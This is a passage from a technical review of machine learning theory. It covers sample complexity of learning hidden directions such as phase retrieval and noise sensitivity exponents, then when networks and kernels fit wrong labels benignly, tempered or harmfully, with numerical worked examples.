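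The theory of networks that need only about d examples does not yet cover targets that are still staircases after the labels are transformed. Montanari and Wang report that, for generic targets, a spectral method that finds directions one after another can find the hard ones with a number of examples proportional to d. Zhang and colleagues' theorem for networks excludes these staircases, and they say it is unclear how to extend the theorem to include them.

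### A twelvefold gap in phase retrieval

Exponents hide constant factors, and these can be large even for simple targets. *Phase retrieval* is the problem of finding u from the labels y = (u·x)². Its generative exponent is 2, so the best methods need a number of examples proportional to d. For even single-index targets, the best known efficient methods begin to find u when n/d exceeds

1 / E[(E[z² − 1 | y])²].

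*A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (Defilippis, Krzakala and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula, which earlier work established. In phase retrieval the label determines z² exactly, so the inner average is z² − 1. Its mean square is 2, so the threshold is 0.5. This is also the information-theoretic limit, so no method can do better. For z²e^(−z²) the inner average is always zero, so the threshold is infinite, which agrees with the d² requirement.

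Montanari and Wang measured how close a network comes to the best threshold. They trained a single neuron with a GeLU activation, a smooth version of the ReLU, on noiseless phase retrieval with d between 1,000 and 4,000. They started the neuron in a random direction and ran full-batch gradient descent with a Huber loss for up to 1,000 steps. They counted a run as a success if the correlation with u reached 0.5. Over 60 runs per setting, the success rate jumped from near zero to near one at n/d of about 6, roughly twelve times the best threshold. At d = 1,000, this is about 6,000 examples, compared with 500 at the best threshold.

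Changing the activation to 9(1 − e^(−z²/9)), which is close to z² near zero, lowered the threshold to about 3.6. The GeLU neuron needed about a fifth as many examples when it started from the best spectral method's estimate as when it started at random. So a large part of the gap comes from the search for u, not from what the neuron can represent.

The explanation lies in the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes how the loss curves in each direction. For a single neuron it is

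H = (1/n) Σᵢ gᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ,

where gᵢ depends on the label yᵢ and the neuron's current output. Most eigenvalues of H form a continuous band, whose width reflects the limited number of examples. If gᵢ tends to be lower for inputs with a large (u·xᵢ)², the direction u pulls one eigenvalue downwards. With few examples the band hides this eigenvalue. With more examples the band narrows, and above the threshold a negative eigenvalue separates from it. Its eigenvector correlates with u, and the loss curves downwards along it, so gradient descent has a way to reach u.

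The best spectral method uses a matrix of the same form but chooses the weights gᵢ to make u stand out as much as possible. In a network, the loss, the activation and the earlier training steps determine these weights, which generally makes u stand out less. Montanari and Wang calculated that the threshold for the GeLU neuron rises from 4.35 at the start of training to 5.85 after ten steps, then levels off near 6.05. During these steps the neuron learns nothing about u, and its overfitting to the training data makes u harder to find.

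The same mechanism predicts a delayed drop in test error, known as *grokking*. In the earlier simulation with 87,500 examples (n/d = 17.5), the neuron turned towards u, and test loss fell, only after about 80 steps. In another set of runs with a step size of 0.5, the neuron turned after about 100 steps at n/d = 15 and about 300 at n/d = 10, but never at n/d = 5, which is below the threshold. At n/d = 50 it learned quickly, and the gap between training and test loss stayed small. The delay grows near the threshold because the negative eigenvalue lies closer to the band and the downward path is harder to distinguish from the others. Late generalisation also occurs on XOR data, where the class depends on whether two signs agree.

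Montanari and Wang's proof about the Hessian covers a single neuron and, approximately, very wide networks, after any fixed number of steps. Their formula for the late-training threshold also assumes that the early dynamics settle down. The last step, that gradient descent follows the negative eigenvector to u, is still a hypothesis, supported by a heuristic argument and the close match between predicted and observed thresholds. The cases of networks with more than one but still few neurons, and of non-Gaussian inputs, remain open.

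### When the labels are noisy

A generative exponent above 2 usually requires an exact cancellation. For example, replacing z²e^(−z²) with z²e^(−1.1z²) upsets the balance between the two possible values of z², and the exponent drops to 2. The new target is still hard to learn, because by the formula for the efficient threshold, the best known methods begin to find u only at about 74 examples per dimension, compared with 0.5 for phase retrieval. Defilippis and colleagues describe targets with higher exponents as fine-tuned, with parities as the notable exception. They show that for a much wider range of targets, label noise creates a gap between what the data determine and what efficient methods can find.

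They study labels of the form

y = √λ σ(u·x) + ξ,

where σ is an even function, ξ is Gaussian noise with variance 1, and λ is the signal-to-noise ratio. The *noise sensitivity exponent* β is the smallest whole number for which

E[σ(z)^β (z² − 1)] ≠ 0.

Defilippis and colleagues prove that, as λ goes to zero, the data determine a direction correlated with u once n/d is of order 1/λ, whatever β is. They also prove that approximate message passing, a family of iterative algorithms that is optimal among first-order methods, needs n/d of order 1/λ^β to find such a direction.

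The target h₄(u·x) illustrates the difference. Its labels are uncorrelated with z² − 1, so an algorithm has to transform them, for instance by squaring. Given z, the average of y² is λσ(z)² + 1, and σ(z)² does correlate with z² − 1. But squaring reduces the signal from √λ to λ, while the noise is still of order one. The number of examples needed scales with the inverse square of the signal, so it grows as 1/λ² instead of 1/λ. If the signal-to-noise ratio falls tenfold, an efficient method needs a hundred times as many examples, although ten times as many would contain enough information.

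Noise can therefore make a direction hard to learn even when fitting the noise would do little harm to a predictor already given that direction. This affects ordinary functions too. Any even target with a quadratic Hermite component has β = 1 and avoids the gap, but most of the others have β = 2, including h₄ and the higher even Hermite polynomials. Defilippis and colleagues find no polynomial of degree below 20 with a finite exponent above 2, though they construct other functions with exponents of 3 and 4. For targets with generative exponent k above 2, they expect a requirement of about d^(k/2)/λ^β for a suitably generalised β, but have not proved this.

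A similar gap appears without any label noise when the target is a sum of many neurons,

(1/√p) Σⱼ σ(uⱼ·x).

When an algorithm looks for one of the p directions, the other p − 1 terms act as noise, so the signal-to-noise ratio is about 1/p. For even σ, Defilippis and colleagues prove that efficient recovery needs n/d of order p^β when p is large. Their non-rigorous calculations from statistical physics give an information-theoretic requirement of order p. With β = 2 and p = 100 neurons, the two requirements differ by a factor of about 100, ignoring constants.

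## How can a trained network fit wrong labels without harm?

A network can fit a wrong label harmlessly if every training input has a private part that no other input shares. Gradient descent can then memorise the wrong label from the private part and learn the correct rule from the part shared by all inputs of a class. The weak directions in linear regression absorb noise similarly. Networks that learn features lack the exact split between signal and noise that makes the linear case easy to analyse, so proofs outside the kernel regime track the weights step by step, on artificial data simple enough to allow this.

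### One patch of signal and one of noise

*Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) uses inputs made of two patches of d numbers each, a crude model of images in which only some regions show the object. One patch is ŷμ, where ŷ is the true class, +1 or −1, and μ is a fixed signal vector. The other is a Gaussian noise vector ξ, drawn separately for each example, with variance σ² in each coordinate. *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks* (Kou, Chen and colleagues, 2023) adds wrong labels by letting the observed label y differ from ŷ with probability p.

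The network has m positive and m negative filters. Each filter is a vector w of d weights, and its response to an input is the sum of the ReLUs of its inner products with the two patches. The output f(x) is the average response of the positive filters minus that of the negative ones, and its sign is the predicted class. Training changes only the filters, minimising the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−y f(x))), which approaches zero as the output grows in the direction of the label y.

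Each gradient step adds multiples of the training patches to a filter, so at any time

w = w₀ ± γ μ/‖μ‖² + Σᵢ ρᵢ ξᵢ/‖ξᵢ‖²,

with a plus sign for positive filters and a minus sign for negative ones. Here w₀ is the small random starting value. The signal coefficient γ is roughly the filter's response to the signal patch of its own class, and the noise coefficient ρᵢ is roughly its response to the noise patch of example i.

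A step raises ρᵢ in proportion to ‖ξᵢ‖², which is about σ²d, but only example i contributes. It raises γ in proportion to the usually much smaller ‖μ‖², but all the correctly labelled examples contribute. The ratio γ/ρᵢ is therefore about

n‖μ‖²/(σ²d) = n·SNR²,

where the signal-to-noise ratio SNR = ‖μ‖/(σ√d) is the length of the signal patch divided by that of a noise patch. Kou and colleagues prove that the ratio of γ to the sum of the noise coefficients keeps the same order of magnitude throughout training.

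The flipped examples push γ down, and they could outweigh the others if their losses stayed much larger. This doesn't happen when n·SNR² is small, because each example's output then depends mostly on its own noise coefficient, and these coefficients grow at similar rates. An example that falls behind has a steeper loss and catches up. So the loss gradients of any two examples stay within a constant factor of each other, and a small share of flipped labels cannot stop γ from growing.

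At a flipped training example, the noise patch contributes ρᵢ towards the wrong label and the signal patch contributes γ towards the true class. The network fits the wrong label if γ is smaller than ρᵢ, which requires n·SNR² to be below about 1. At a new input, the noise patch is almost perpendicular to all the stored ones. Each stored patch contributes about ρ/√d with a random sign, where ρ is the typical size of the ρᵢ, so all n together contribute about ρ√(n/d). The signal decides the prediction if γ is larger than this. Squaring both sides gives the condition

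n‖μ‖⁴/(σ⁴d) > 1.

Kou and colleagues prove that this is the dividing line, up to constants. On both sides of it, gradient descent brings the training loss as close to zero as desired. If n‖μ‖⁴ ≥ C₁σ⁴d, the test error against noisy labels is at most

p + exp(−n‖μ‖⁴/(C₂σ⁴d)),

where p is the best achievable error. If n‖μ‖⁴ ≤ C₃σ⁴d, the test error is at least p + 0.1. The table evaluates the rough calculation for n = 100, d = 1,000,000 and σ = 1, so that a noise patch has a length of about 1,000. The responses are in units of ρ, without constants.

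| Length of μ | Response to the signal | Random response to new noise | n‖μ‖⁴/(σ⁴d) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0025 | 0.01 | 0.06 | Harmful: right about 60% of the time on clean labels |
| 20 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 16 | Benign |
| 100 | 1 | 0.01 | 10,000 | Outside the theorem, since γ is as large as ρ |

In the middle row, the response to the signal is only 4% of the response to a memorised patch, which is too small to stop the network from fitting a flipped label. But the signal response is four times the typical disturbance at a new input, so predictions on new inputs are almost always right.

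The theorem also requires d to be at least of order n² and n‖μ‖²/σ², up to logarithms, and p to be below a small constant. These conditions seem stricter than necessary. In one simulation by Kou and colleagues, with 20 examples, 10% flipped labels and ‖μ‖ = 5, d was only 100, smaller than both n² (400) and n‖μ‖² (500). Test error still reached the optimal 10% while the training loss fell towards zero.

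Cao and colleagues' earlier threshold is different because they raise the ReLU to a power q > 2. A filter's response then grows faster the larger it already is, so whichever of the signal and noise responses becomes large first fits the training data before the other has grown much. Up to logarithmic factors, the test loss becomes small if n·SNR^q is above 1 and stays at a constant level if it is below 1. With q = 3 and n = 1,000, the threshold is at SNR = 0.1. A signal patch a fifth as long as the noise gives n·SNR³ = 8, so the test loss becomes small, while one a twentieth as long gives 0.125, so the loss stays at a constant level.

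All the training labels in Cao and colleagues' theorem are correct, and in the benign regime the noise coefficients stay near their small starting values, so the network ignores the noise instead of fitting it harmlessly. Cao and colleagues remark that flipped labels would not change their main message, but this part of the theorem would fail, because the network can fit a flipped label only through the noise patch. For q = 3, the theorem also requires d to be at least of order m⁴n⁴, which is 10¹² for m = 10 filters and n = 100 examples.

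### Two clusters with flipped labels

The signal and the noise can also overlap. Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett (2022), in *Benign Overfitting without Linearity*, add them together, so that each input is

x = ŷμ + z.

If z is standard Gaussian noise, the inputs form two round clusters centred at μ and −μ. A small constant fraction of the labels are wrong, and an adversary may choose which inputs are more likely to be mislabelled. The network has two layers, any number of neurons and a smoothed leaky ReLU, whose slope is smaller for negative inputs but never zero.

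In high dimensions, the training inputs are nearly orthogonal. With d = 1,000,000 and ‖μ‖ = 20, each input has squared length about 1,000,000. The inner product of two different inputs is the sum of ±400 from the cluster centres and a random part of size about 1,000, so it is about a thousandth of the squared length.

This lets the network memorise the examples one by one. A gradient step for example i changes the output at example k in proportion to xᵢ·xₖ times the product of each neuron's slopes at the two inputs, averaged over neurons. The slopes lie between a positive constant and 1, so whatever the weights are, a step that moves the output at xᵢ by 1 moves the output at xₖ by only about 0.001. The examples therefore interfere little with each other, even if the features change completely. Frei and colleagues use this to show that the losses of all examples fall at similar rates, the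 same kind of balance as in the patch model.

Their theorem guarantees that gradient descent fits every training label and reaches a test error of at most

p + 2 exp(−n‖μ‖⁴/(Cd)),

where p is again the noise rate. The exponent contains the same ratio as in the patch model, with σ = 1. The dimension conditions are also similar, with d at least of order n² and n‖μ‖², up to logarithms.

The result is outside the kernel regime. The first step alone moves the weights farther than their initial norm, by a factor proportional to ‖μ‖, and the weights grow without limit as the logistic loss approaches zero. But a linear classifier could also learn everything the theorem requires the network to learn.

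### A strong signal can prevent overfitting

The logistic loss never reaches zero, so every example continues to affect the weights. The *hinge loss*, max(0, 1 − y f(x)), is zero once y f(x) reaches 1. *Training shallow ReLU networks on noisy data using hinge loss* (George, Murray and colleagues, 2023) shows that training with this loss may end without fitting the flipped labels.

Their inputs have length 1. A share s of each input's squared length lies along a direction common to all inputs, with its sign given by the true class. The rest lies in a random direction specific to that input. Each class has n training examples, k of which have flipped labels. The table gives their three results, omitting constants in the ranges, and the values for n = 100, k = 10 and d = 1,000,000.

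| Signal share s | Values in the example | Labels fitted | Test error on clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/√(nd) | Below 0.0001 | All | At least 1/8 |
| √(log n / d) to 1/n | 0.002 to 0.01 | All | At most exp(−c d s²) |
| 1/n to 1/k | 0.01 to 0.1 | Only the correct ones | At most exp(−c d s²) |

In the third case, the correctly labelled examples push the weights so far along the common direction that no neuron still responds to a flipped example. A ReLU has zero slope when it is off, so the flipped example stops affecting the weights and its loss stays at 1. To fit a flipped label, the network needs at least one neuron with the matching output sign that keeps responding to that example throughout training. George and colleagues prove that the network has such neurons in the middle range.

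Their theorems do not cover values of s between 0.0001 and 0.002. Frei and colleagues' result, rescaled by George and colleagues to inputs of length 1, suggests that overfitting is benign in this range too, at least with the logistic loss and a leaky activation. A leaky ReLU also rules out this form of the third outcome, because its slope is never zero. So whether a network overfits at all can depend on its loss and activation as well as the data.

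### Clusters that no line can separate

*Benign Overfitting and Grokking in ReLU Networks for XOR Cluster Data* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gave the first proof that a neural network classifier can overfit benignly on data that no linear rule can separate. The data form four Gaussian clusters, with the positive class centred at μ₁ and −μ₁ and the negative class at μ₂ and −μ₂, where μ₁ and μ₂ are perpendicular and equally long. A small fraction of the labels are flipped. Any linear rule through the origin assigns opposite labels to x and −x, although both belong to the same class, so it is right only half the time.

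They train the first layer of a two-layer ReLU network with the logistic loss, starting from very small weights. The theorem describes three facts about the course of training:

- After one gradient step, the network fits every training label, including the flipped ones, but its error on new clean data is close to 50%.
- It continues to fit every training label until at least step √n.
- From about step n^0.01 to step √n, its error on new clean data is at most exp(−c n^2.01) for some constant c > 0.

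The first step produces an almost linear classifier. At the start, the output is close to zero everywhere, so all examples have the same loss gradient. Each neuron's weights become a multiple of the sum of yᵢxᵢ over the examples that activate it. Neurons with positive and negative output weights then combine through the identity max(b, 0) − max(−b, 0) = b, which cancels the nonlinearity. In a wide network, the output at x is close to a positive multiple of

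Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ·x).

At a training input xᵢ, the term yᵢ‖xᵢ‖² is much larger than all the other terms in the sum combined, because the inputs are nearly orthogonal. The sum therefore has the same sign as the observed label, even if that label is wrong. At a new input there is no such term, and the rest of the sum is a linear function of x, which cannot solve the problem.

In later steps the neurons specialise. By chance, each neuron starts out active for slightly more examples from one cluster of a pair than from the opposite one, by a margin of the order of √n. If a neuron with a positive output weight (a positive neuron) starts out active for more examples from the cluster at μ₁ than from the one at −μ₁, the correctly labelled examples at μ₁ keep moving its weights towards μ₁, and these updates add up. For neurons with a negative output weight (negative neurons), updates along μ₁ mostly cancel.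 Averaged over the relevant neurons, the positive neurons' alignment with μ₁ grows in proportion to the number of steps t. Once t is large, the negative neurons' alignment with μ₁ is smaller by a factor of about √(n/log n). Positive neurons end up detecting μ₁ or −μ₁, and negative neurons μ₂ or −μ₂, which is enough to classify all four clusters.

The network therefore goes from catastrophic to benign overfitting while its training error stays at zero. Xu and colleagues point out that this happens without weight decay, which earlier work had found crucial for such delayed generalisation. Whether the network fits the flipped labels before it generalises also depends on the strength of the signal. Xu and colleagues report that in an earlier analysis with longer cluster centres, the network learned to classify clean data before it had fitted the flipped labels.

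The conditions are much more demanding than for two clusters. They require ‖μ‖² ≥ C n^0.51 √d and d ≥ C n²‖μ‖², where ‖μ‖ is the common length of the centres, so d must be at least of order n^5.02. With 100 examples, that is about 10 billion dimensions, even if the constants are 1. The guarantee also holds only up to step √n (step 10 for 100 examples), because the proof relies on the loss gradients of all examples staying almost equal. The long-run behaviour is an open question.

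### When the signal is as strong as the memorised noise

Kou and colleagues' proof assumes that γ is much smaller than the noise coefficients, so the network learns clean and flipped examples at about the same speed. In *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process*, Han, Huang and colleagues (2025) study the same patch model when n·SNR² is of constant order and γ is comparable to the noise coefficients, as in the last row of the earlier table. They find that learning has two stages.

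In the first stage, γ grows slightly ahead of the noise coefficients, and the network assigns every training example to its true class, even if its label was flipped. The loss is then at most log 2 (the logistic loss of an output of zero) on each clean example and at least log 2 on each flipped one. This gives a theoretical basis for the common practice of discarding high-loss examples as probably mislabelled.

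In the second stage, the flipped examples dominate because their losses are larger. Their noise coefficients keep growing and overtake the signal for a constant fraction of all the training examples, so the network fits those wrong labels. According to the theorem, stopping after the first stage gives a test error of at most exp(−d/(C′n)) for some constant C′, whereas training to convergence gives a test error of at least half the flip rate (or half the smaller rate, if the classes have different flip rates).

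The second bound depends on unusual test data, in which each input contains the noise patch of a randomly chosen training example, with fresh noise added. If that example had a flipped label that the network memorised, the patch can make the network give the wrong answer again. Han and colleagues justify this as a model of *spurious features*, such as backgrounds that recur in training and test images. The theorem does not show harm on new inputs with entirely fresh noise. For such inputs, the rough calculation for the patch model suggests that the signal would outweigh the noise by about 100 to 1 in the last row of the table.

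Their experiments show the same order of events. They trained a VGG network on the aeroplane and car images in CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels flipped. Accuracy on the flipped examples, measured against the wrong labels, first fell and then rose to 100%. Test accuracy stayed below that of a network trained without flips, but this comparison cannot separate the effect of fitting the wrong labels from that of having fewer correct ones to learn from.

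### Noise that contains information about the class

In the patch model, the private part of an input is useless for classifying other inputs. But in real images, an unusual cat still shares some unusual features with other cats, so Xu and Chen (2025), in *Rethinking Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, give each class its own noise distribution. The noise patch of an example in class k is Aₖζ, where ζ is random and the matrix Aₖ determines which directions vary together in that class. All training labels in their model are correct.

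As before, a strong enough signal leads to good predictions. Xu and Chen find that the memorised noise can also help, if the *noise correlation ratio*

nₖ‖AₖᵀAₖ‖² / (nⱼ‖AₖᵀAⱼ‖²)

is large for every other class j. Here nₖ is the number of training examples in class k, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The ratio measures how much the noise in class k resembles other noise in its class compared with noise in class j. Suppose each class's noise varies equally over its own set of coordinates, and two classes share a tenth of them. With equally many examples the ratio is 10. If class j then gets ten times as many examples, the ratio falls to 1. This may help explain why extra data for a common class can reduce accuracy on a rare one.

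The benefit applies to *long-tailed* (atypical) examples, for which the error bound shrinks exponentially as the noise correlation ratio grows. Overfitting is harmful only if both this ratio and the corresponding ratio for the signal are small. However, Xu and Chen define an example as long-tailed if its noise patch produces an unusually strong response in the trained neurons for its correct class, so the definition already favours examples that the network is likely to classify correctly.

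Memorising an unusual example with a correct label is different from memorising a wrong label. Xu and Chen's result helps explain why fitting every example can improve predictions on real data, but it does not show that fitting wrong labels improves them.

### Flipping labels on purpose

If the signal is too weak, a network trained in the ordinary way memorises the noise patches and predicts badly. *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization* (Huang, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that adding label noise during training can prevent this. The paper uses the patch model with correct labels, a squared ReLU and n·SNR² well below 1. At each step, the algorithm flips each training label independently with a small probability, then takes an ordinary gradient step.

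With a squared ReLU, the signal coefficient initially grows exponentially at a rate proportional to ‖μ‖², and each noise coefficient does so at a rate proportional to σ²d/n. When n·SNR² is below 1, the noise coefficients grow faster, so standard gradient descent fits the training labels through the noise patches. The loss gradients shrink towards zero before the signal coefficient has grown much, and the test error stays at 0.24 or more.

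Random label flips stop the noise coefficients from growing beyond a constant level. When an example's label is flipped, a larger noise coefficient makes the loss steeper, so the gradient step reduces the coefficient more. The gradients therefore never vanish, and the signal keeps growing because most labels are correct at any given step. The test error falls to at most 2 exp(−Cd/n²) for a constant C, and this bound is small when d is much larger than n².

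The training loss stays at a constant level, so this method avoids memorisation instead of making it harmless. Huang and colleagues estimate that, for suitable settings, it also needs more steps than standard training, by a factor of order 1/(n·SNR²).

In an experiment with a VGG-16 network on part of CIFAR-10, noise of increasing strength was added to the fine detail of the images. Training with random flips gave better test accuracy at every noise level, and its advantage grew with the noise.

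The results for the patch model also show how much the activation matters. For n = 100, d = 1,000,000 and a signal of length 20, SNR is 0.02. By Kou and colleagues' threshold, overfitting with an ordinary ReLU is benign, since n‖μ‖⁴/(σ⁴d) is 16. With a squared ReLU, n·SNR² is 0.04, and standard training falls on the harmful side. The ReLU network keeps a small signal coefficient that is just large enough to decide new cases, whereas the squared ReLU lets the faster-growing noise leave the signal behind. (This comparison leaves out constants and logarithms.)

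### Would a fixed rule do as well?

For two clusters, the sum that describes the XOR network after one step is already a good classifier. It predicts the sign of

Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ·x),

and needs no training. Take n = 100, d = 1,000,000, ‖μ‖ = 20 and 10% flipped labels. At a training input, its own term is about 1,000,000 in the direction of the observed label. The other terms add up to only a few tens of thousands, so the rule fits every label. At a new input, the cluster centres contribute about 32,000 towards the true class, and the random part is about 10,000. The rule is therefore right more than 99.9% of the time on clean labels.

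The ratio n‖μ‖⁴/d again governs this rule, up to constants. The rule also works for the patch model, because adding an input's two patches gives ŷμ + ξ, which is an input from the two-cluster model. Frei and colleagues acknowledge that the best classifier for their data is linear and that their results resemble earlier ones for linear classifiers. They also cite a lower bound showing that, for Gaussian clusters with randomly flipped labels, no method can improve the exponent by more than a constant factor. Feature learning can therefore barely reduce the number of samples needed on these data.

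XOR clusters do rule out a linear classifier, but not a kernel method. Replace the inner product in the rule with its square:

Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ·x)².

Under Xu and colleagues' conditions, this rule also fits every training label and predicts well. At the smallest values they allow for n = 100, with constants set to 1, the inner product of two inputs is about 1.1 million if they are from the same cluster and typically about 105,000 if they are from different classes. Squaring removes the sign difference between opposite clusters and increases the ratio between these two values to about 110. At a training input, the example's own term is still far larger than all the others combined.

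So a similarity measure that ignores the labels matches the theorem's guarantee for the network, with the same number of examples. The lower bounds for rotationally invariant kernels do not apply here because they assume inputs spread evenly over all directions, while these inputs vary far more along μ₁ and μ₂ than along any other direction. Xu and colleagues cite a separate proof that feature-learning networks need fewer examples than the tangent kernel on XOR data, but that proof concerns regularised networks and correct labels.

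Theorems on benign overfitting and on sample-efficient feature learning also require very different amounts of data. To find a hidden direction in d-dimensional inputs that vary equally in every direction, a network needs at least on the order of d examples. The proofs for flipped labels in the patch and cluster models require the number of examples, n, to be at most about √d. The networks in these proofs can learn from so few examples only because the signal direction stands out in the inputs themselves.

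Real data sets rarely have so few examples relative to their dimension. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, so n² is 2.5 billion, about 800,000 times the dimension. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) notes that almost all work on benign overfitting in neural networks requires the dimension to be well above the number of examples. Frei and colleagues leave open whether a network with enough weights to fit its training data can overfit benignly when there are more examples than input dimensions.

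## Does harmless fitting of noise need high-dimensional inputs?

The proofs that trained networks can fit wrong labels harmlessly require inputs with many more dimensions than there are training examples. In most applications, the dimension is fixed and the data set grows. In that setting, whether fitting noise can be harmless depends on how much of the input space each wrong label affects.

### How far a wrong label reaches

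Place n training inputs at random on the interval from 0 to 1 and join their labels with straight lines. Suppose the true class is +1 everywhere, but noise turns a share p of the labels into −1. Between a correct label and a wrong one, the line crosses zero halfway, so half of the gap gets the wrong class. Between two wrong labels, the whole gap does. On average, the share of the interval with the wrong class is

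2p(1 − p) · ½ + p² = p.

This does not depend on n, because more data narrows the gaps but adds wrong labels at the same rate. For regression with noise of variance s², the same kind of average gives an excess error of 2s²/3 once the lines follow the target closely.

The argument carries over to any fixed dimension d. Neighbouring inputs are about n^(−1/d) apart, so a ball of that radius around a training input has a volume of about 1/n. If every wrong label causes wrong predictions in a fixed fraction of its ball, the wrong labels together affect a share of the space that does not shrink as n grows. The fraction depends on the dimension. If a wrong label determines predictions out to half the ball's radius, it affects 2^(−d) of the ball's volume, which is half in one dimension, about a thousandth in ten, and about 10^(−30) in a hundred. Mallinar and colleagues cite an interpolation method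 that divides the space into generalised triangles and whose excess error falls at least as fast as 2^(−d).

For overfitting to be benign in fixed dimension, the fraction of inputs affected by wrong labels must go to zero, not just be small. The region where each wrong label spoils predictions therefore has to shrink faster than the spacing between training inputs.

### Kernels in fixed dimension

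The Laplace kernel, e^(−c‖x − x′‖), cannot fit noise harmlessly for any choice of c, which controls the kernel's width. Rakhlin and Zhai (2018) proved this in *Consistency of Interpolation with Laplace Kernels is a High-Dimensional Phenomenon* for a smooth nonzero target on a ball of fixed odd dimension, with noise of +1 or −1 on every label. With probability approaching 1 as the sample size n grows, the excess error of the minimum-norm interpolator stays above a positive constant for all c at once, so choosing c after looking at the data does not help.

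The proof splits the values of c into two ranges. If c is at most a multiple of n^(1/d), the kernel is at least about as wide as the spacing between inputs. The predictor is then too smooth to return quickly to the target, so it stays wrong in a region around most training inputs. If c is larger, the predictor falls towards zero between training inputs, so it misses the target. Beaglehole, Belkin and Pandit (2022), in *On the Inconsistency of Kernel Ridgeless Regression in Fixed Dimensions*, found the same conflict for Gaussian and Cauchy kernels, with inputs on a regular grid in any fixed dimension.

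These theorems rule out benign overfitting but don't establish how much harm overfitting can do. Mallinar and colleagues estimate the harm from the kernel's eigenvalues, with s²D/(n − D) as the noise part of the error. If the i-th eigenvalue is i^(−α), D/n approaches (α − 1)/α as n grows, so the noise part approaches (α − 1)s².

| Size of the i-th eigenvalue | Example in fixed dimension | Excess error as n grows | Overfitting |
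|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(i logᵅ i), with α > 1 | No well-known kernel | 0 | Benign |
| i^(−α), with α > 1 | Laplace kernel, ReLU tangent kernel | (α − 1)s² | Tempered |
| i^(−log i), or faster decay | Gaussian kernel | Grows without bound | Catastrophic |

α is 1 + 1/d for the Laplace kernel and for the tangent kernel of a ReLU network on a sphere. The predicted excess error is therefore s²/d, which is 10% of the noise variance in ten dimensions and 1% in a hundred.

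The derivation is not rigorous, because it replaces the kernel's features with independent Gaussian variables. This matters in one dimension, where the Laplace interpolator approaches straight lines between neighbouring points. Its excess error is therefore 2s²/3, whereas the rule predicts s². Experiments on spheres by Mallinar and colleagues showed a decline like 1/d but could not determine whether the constant was 1. *Characterizing Overfitting in Kernel Ridgeless Regression Through the Eigenspectrum* (2024) also reports a qualitative difference in overfitting that earlier work missed because of the Gaussian assumption.

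Behavior in the limit of large n can also differ from behavior at practical sample sizes. In higher dimensions, the Gaussian kernel's error starts to grow only at larger sample sizes. Mallinar and colleagues saw no sign of catastrophic overfitting with up to a million examples on a sphere of dimension 1,000.

Fitting noise can be harmful even without exact interpolation. In *Mind the spikes*, Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues (2023) study kernels whose norm measures the size of a function's derivatives, such as the Laplace kernel. For a range of these kernels in fixed dimension, they prove that a function's excess error is at least a constant times s² if the function fits a fixed share of the noise and its norm is at most a fixed multiple of the interpolator's. Gradient descent on the kernel model always satisfies the norm condition, so stopping it before it interpolates does not prevent the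 harm if it has already fitted that share of the noise. Haas and colleagues also prove that interpolation with the tangent kernels of ReLU networks is not benign in fixed dimension, whatever the depth.

### Trained networks from one dimension to thousands

In 2022, Mallinar and colleagues tested trained networks of at most moderate size for the time. They trained a Wide ResNet, an image classifier with 28 layers, to separate animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10 after flipping some of the training labels. They trained it for 60 epochs, until it fitted the labels, and measured its error against the true classes. As the training set grew, this error levelled off above zero. Each additional 10% of labels flipped raised that level by about ten percentage points, as it would for nearest-neighbour prediction.

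The same happened on a much simpler task. The inputs were points on a sphere in ten-dimensional space, all with the same true class. The network had three layers of 1,024 units and trained until its mean squared training error was at most 0.0001. Even with 360,000 examples and only slight label noise, it did not learn to predict that class everywhere.

On images of the digits 0 and 1 from SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, Wide ResNets approached zero error as the data grew if training stopped early, at a point set by cross-validation, but showed tempered overfitting if training continued until they fit every label.

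Kornowski, Yehudai and Shamir (2023), in *From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks*, analysed two-layer networks on the task with a constant true class. Once a network trained with the logistic loss classifies every training example correctly, further training in very small steps turns its weights towards a stationary point of the problem of finding the smallest weights for which y f(x) is at least 1 on every training example.

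In one dimension, Kornowski and colleagues prove that overfitting is tempered at every such stationary point, for any network wide enough to fit the data. The expected error on clean labels is at least a constant times p⁵ and at most a constant times √p. The lower bound comes from runs of five wrong labels, since the network must be negative throughout at least one gap in each run. If the stationary point is also a local minimum, the error is proportional to p. The network's output then follows a straight line from −1 at an isolated wrong label to +1 at the next correct one, as in the straight-line calculation.

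In high dimension, the same preference for small weights makes overfitting benign. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere, the theorem requires d to be at least of order n², up to logarithmic factors, and p to be below a constant. The neurons' offsets let the network output a positive constant with small weights. It needs extra weight only to override that constant at the wrong labels, so the squared size of its weights is proportional to the number of wrong labels. Storing all the correct labels one by one would require much larger weights. The error on clean labels shrinks exponentially in d.

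This result assumes that the squared size of the weights is within a factor of order 1/√p of the smallest possible. For stationary points in general, Kornowski and colleagues require d to be at least of order n⁴m⁴ and p to be at most of order 1/m², where m is the number of neurons. The argument depends on the offsets, because a two-neuron network without them that fits even one wrong label is wrong on at least half of all inputs.

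To cover the range in between, they trained networks of 1,000 neurons on 500 or 2,000 examples in up to 10,000 dimensions, and averaged ten runs. As d grew relative to n, the error on clean labels fell gradually from roughly p to nearly zero. With 500 examples, the theorem would require about 250,000 dimensions even with its constants set to 1, so its condition looks much stricter than necessary. But at noise rates close to one half, the error stayed well above zero even in the highest dimensions. Networks of 50 and 3,000 neurons gave nearly the same results, so width seems to matter little here.

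Kornowski and colleagues study a constant target, which requires no feature learning, so their results don't show whether a network that also has to find a hidden direction would make the same transition. Their results also don't cover fixed dimensions above one or dimensions proportional to n.

### Which interpolators must overfit harmfully

*Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces*, from February 2026, proves a result for fixed dimension that does not depend on a particular kernel or training method. It measures a function's roughness by its Sobolev norm, the sum of

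(∫ |Dg(x)|^q dx)^(1/q)

over the function g itself and all its derivatives Dg up to order k. The theorem applies to every function that meets two conditions:

- It fits every training label exactly.
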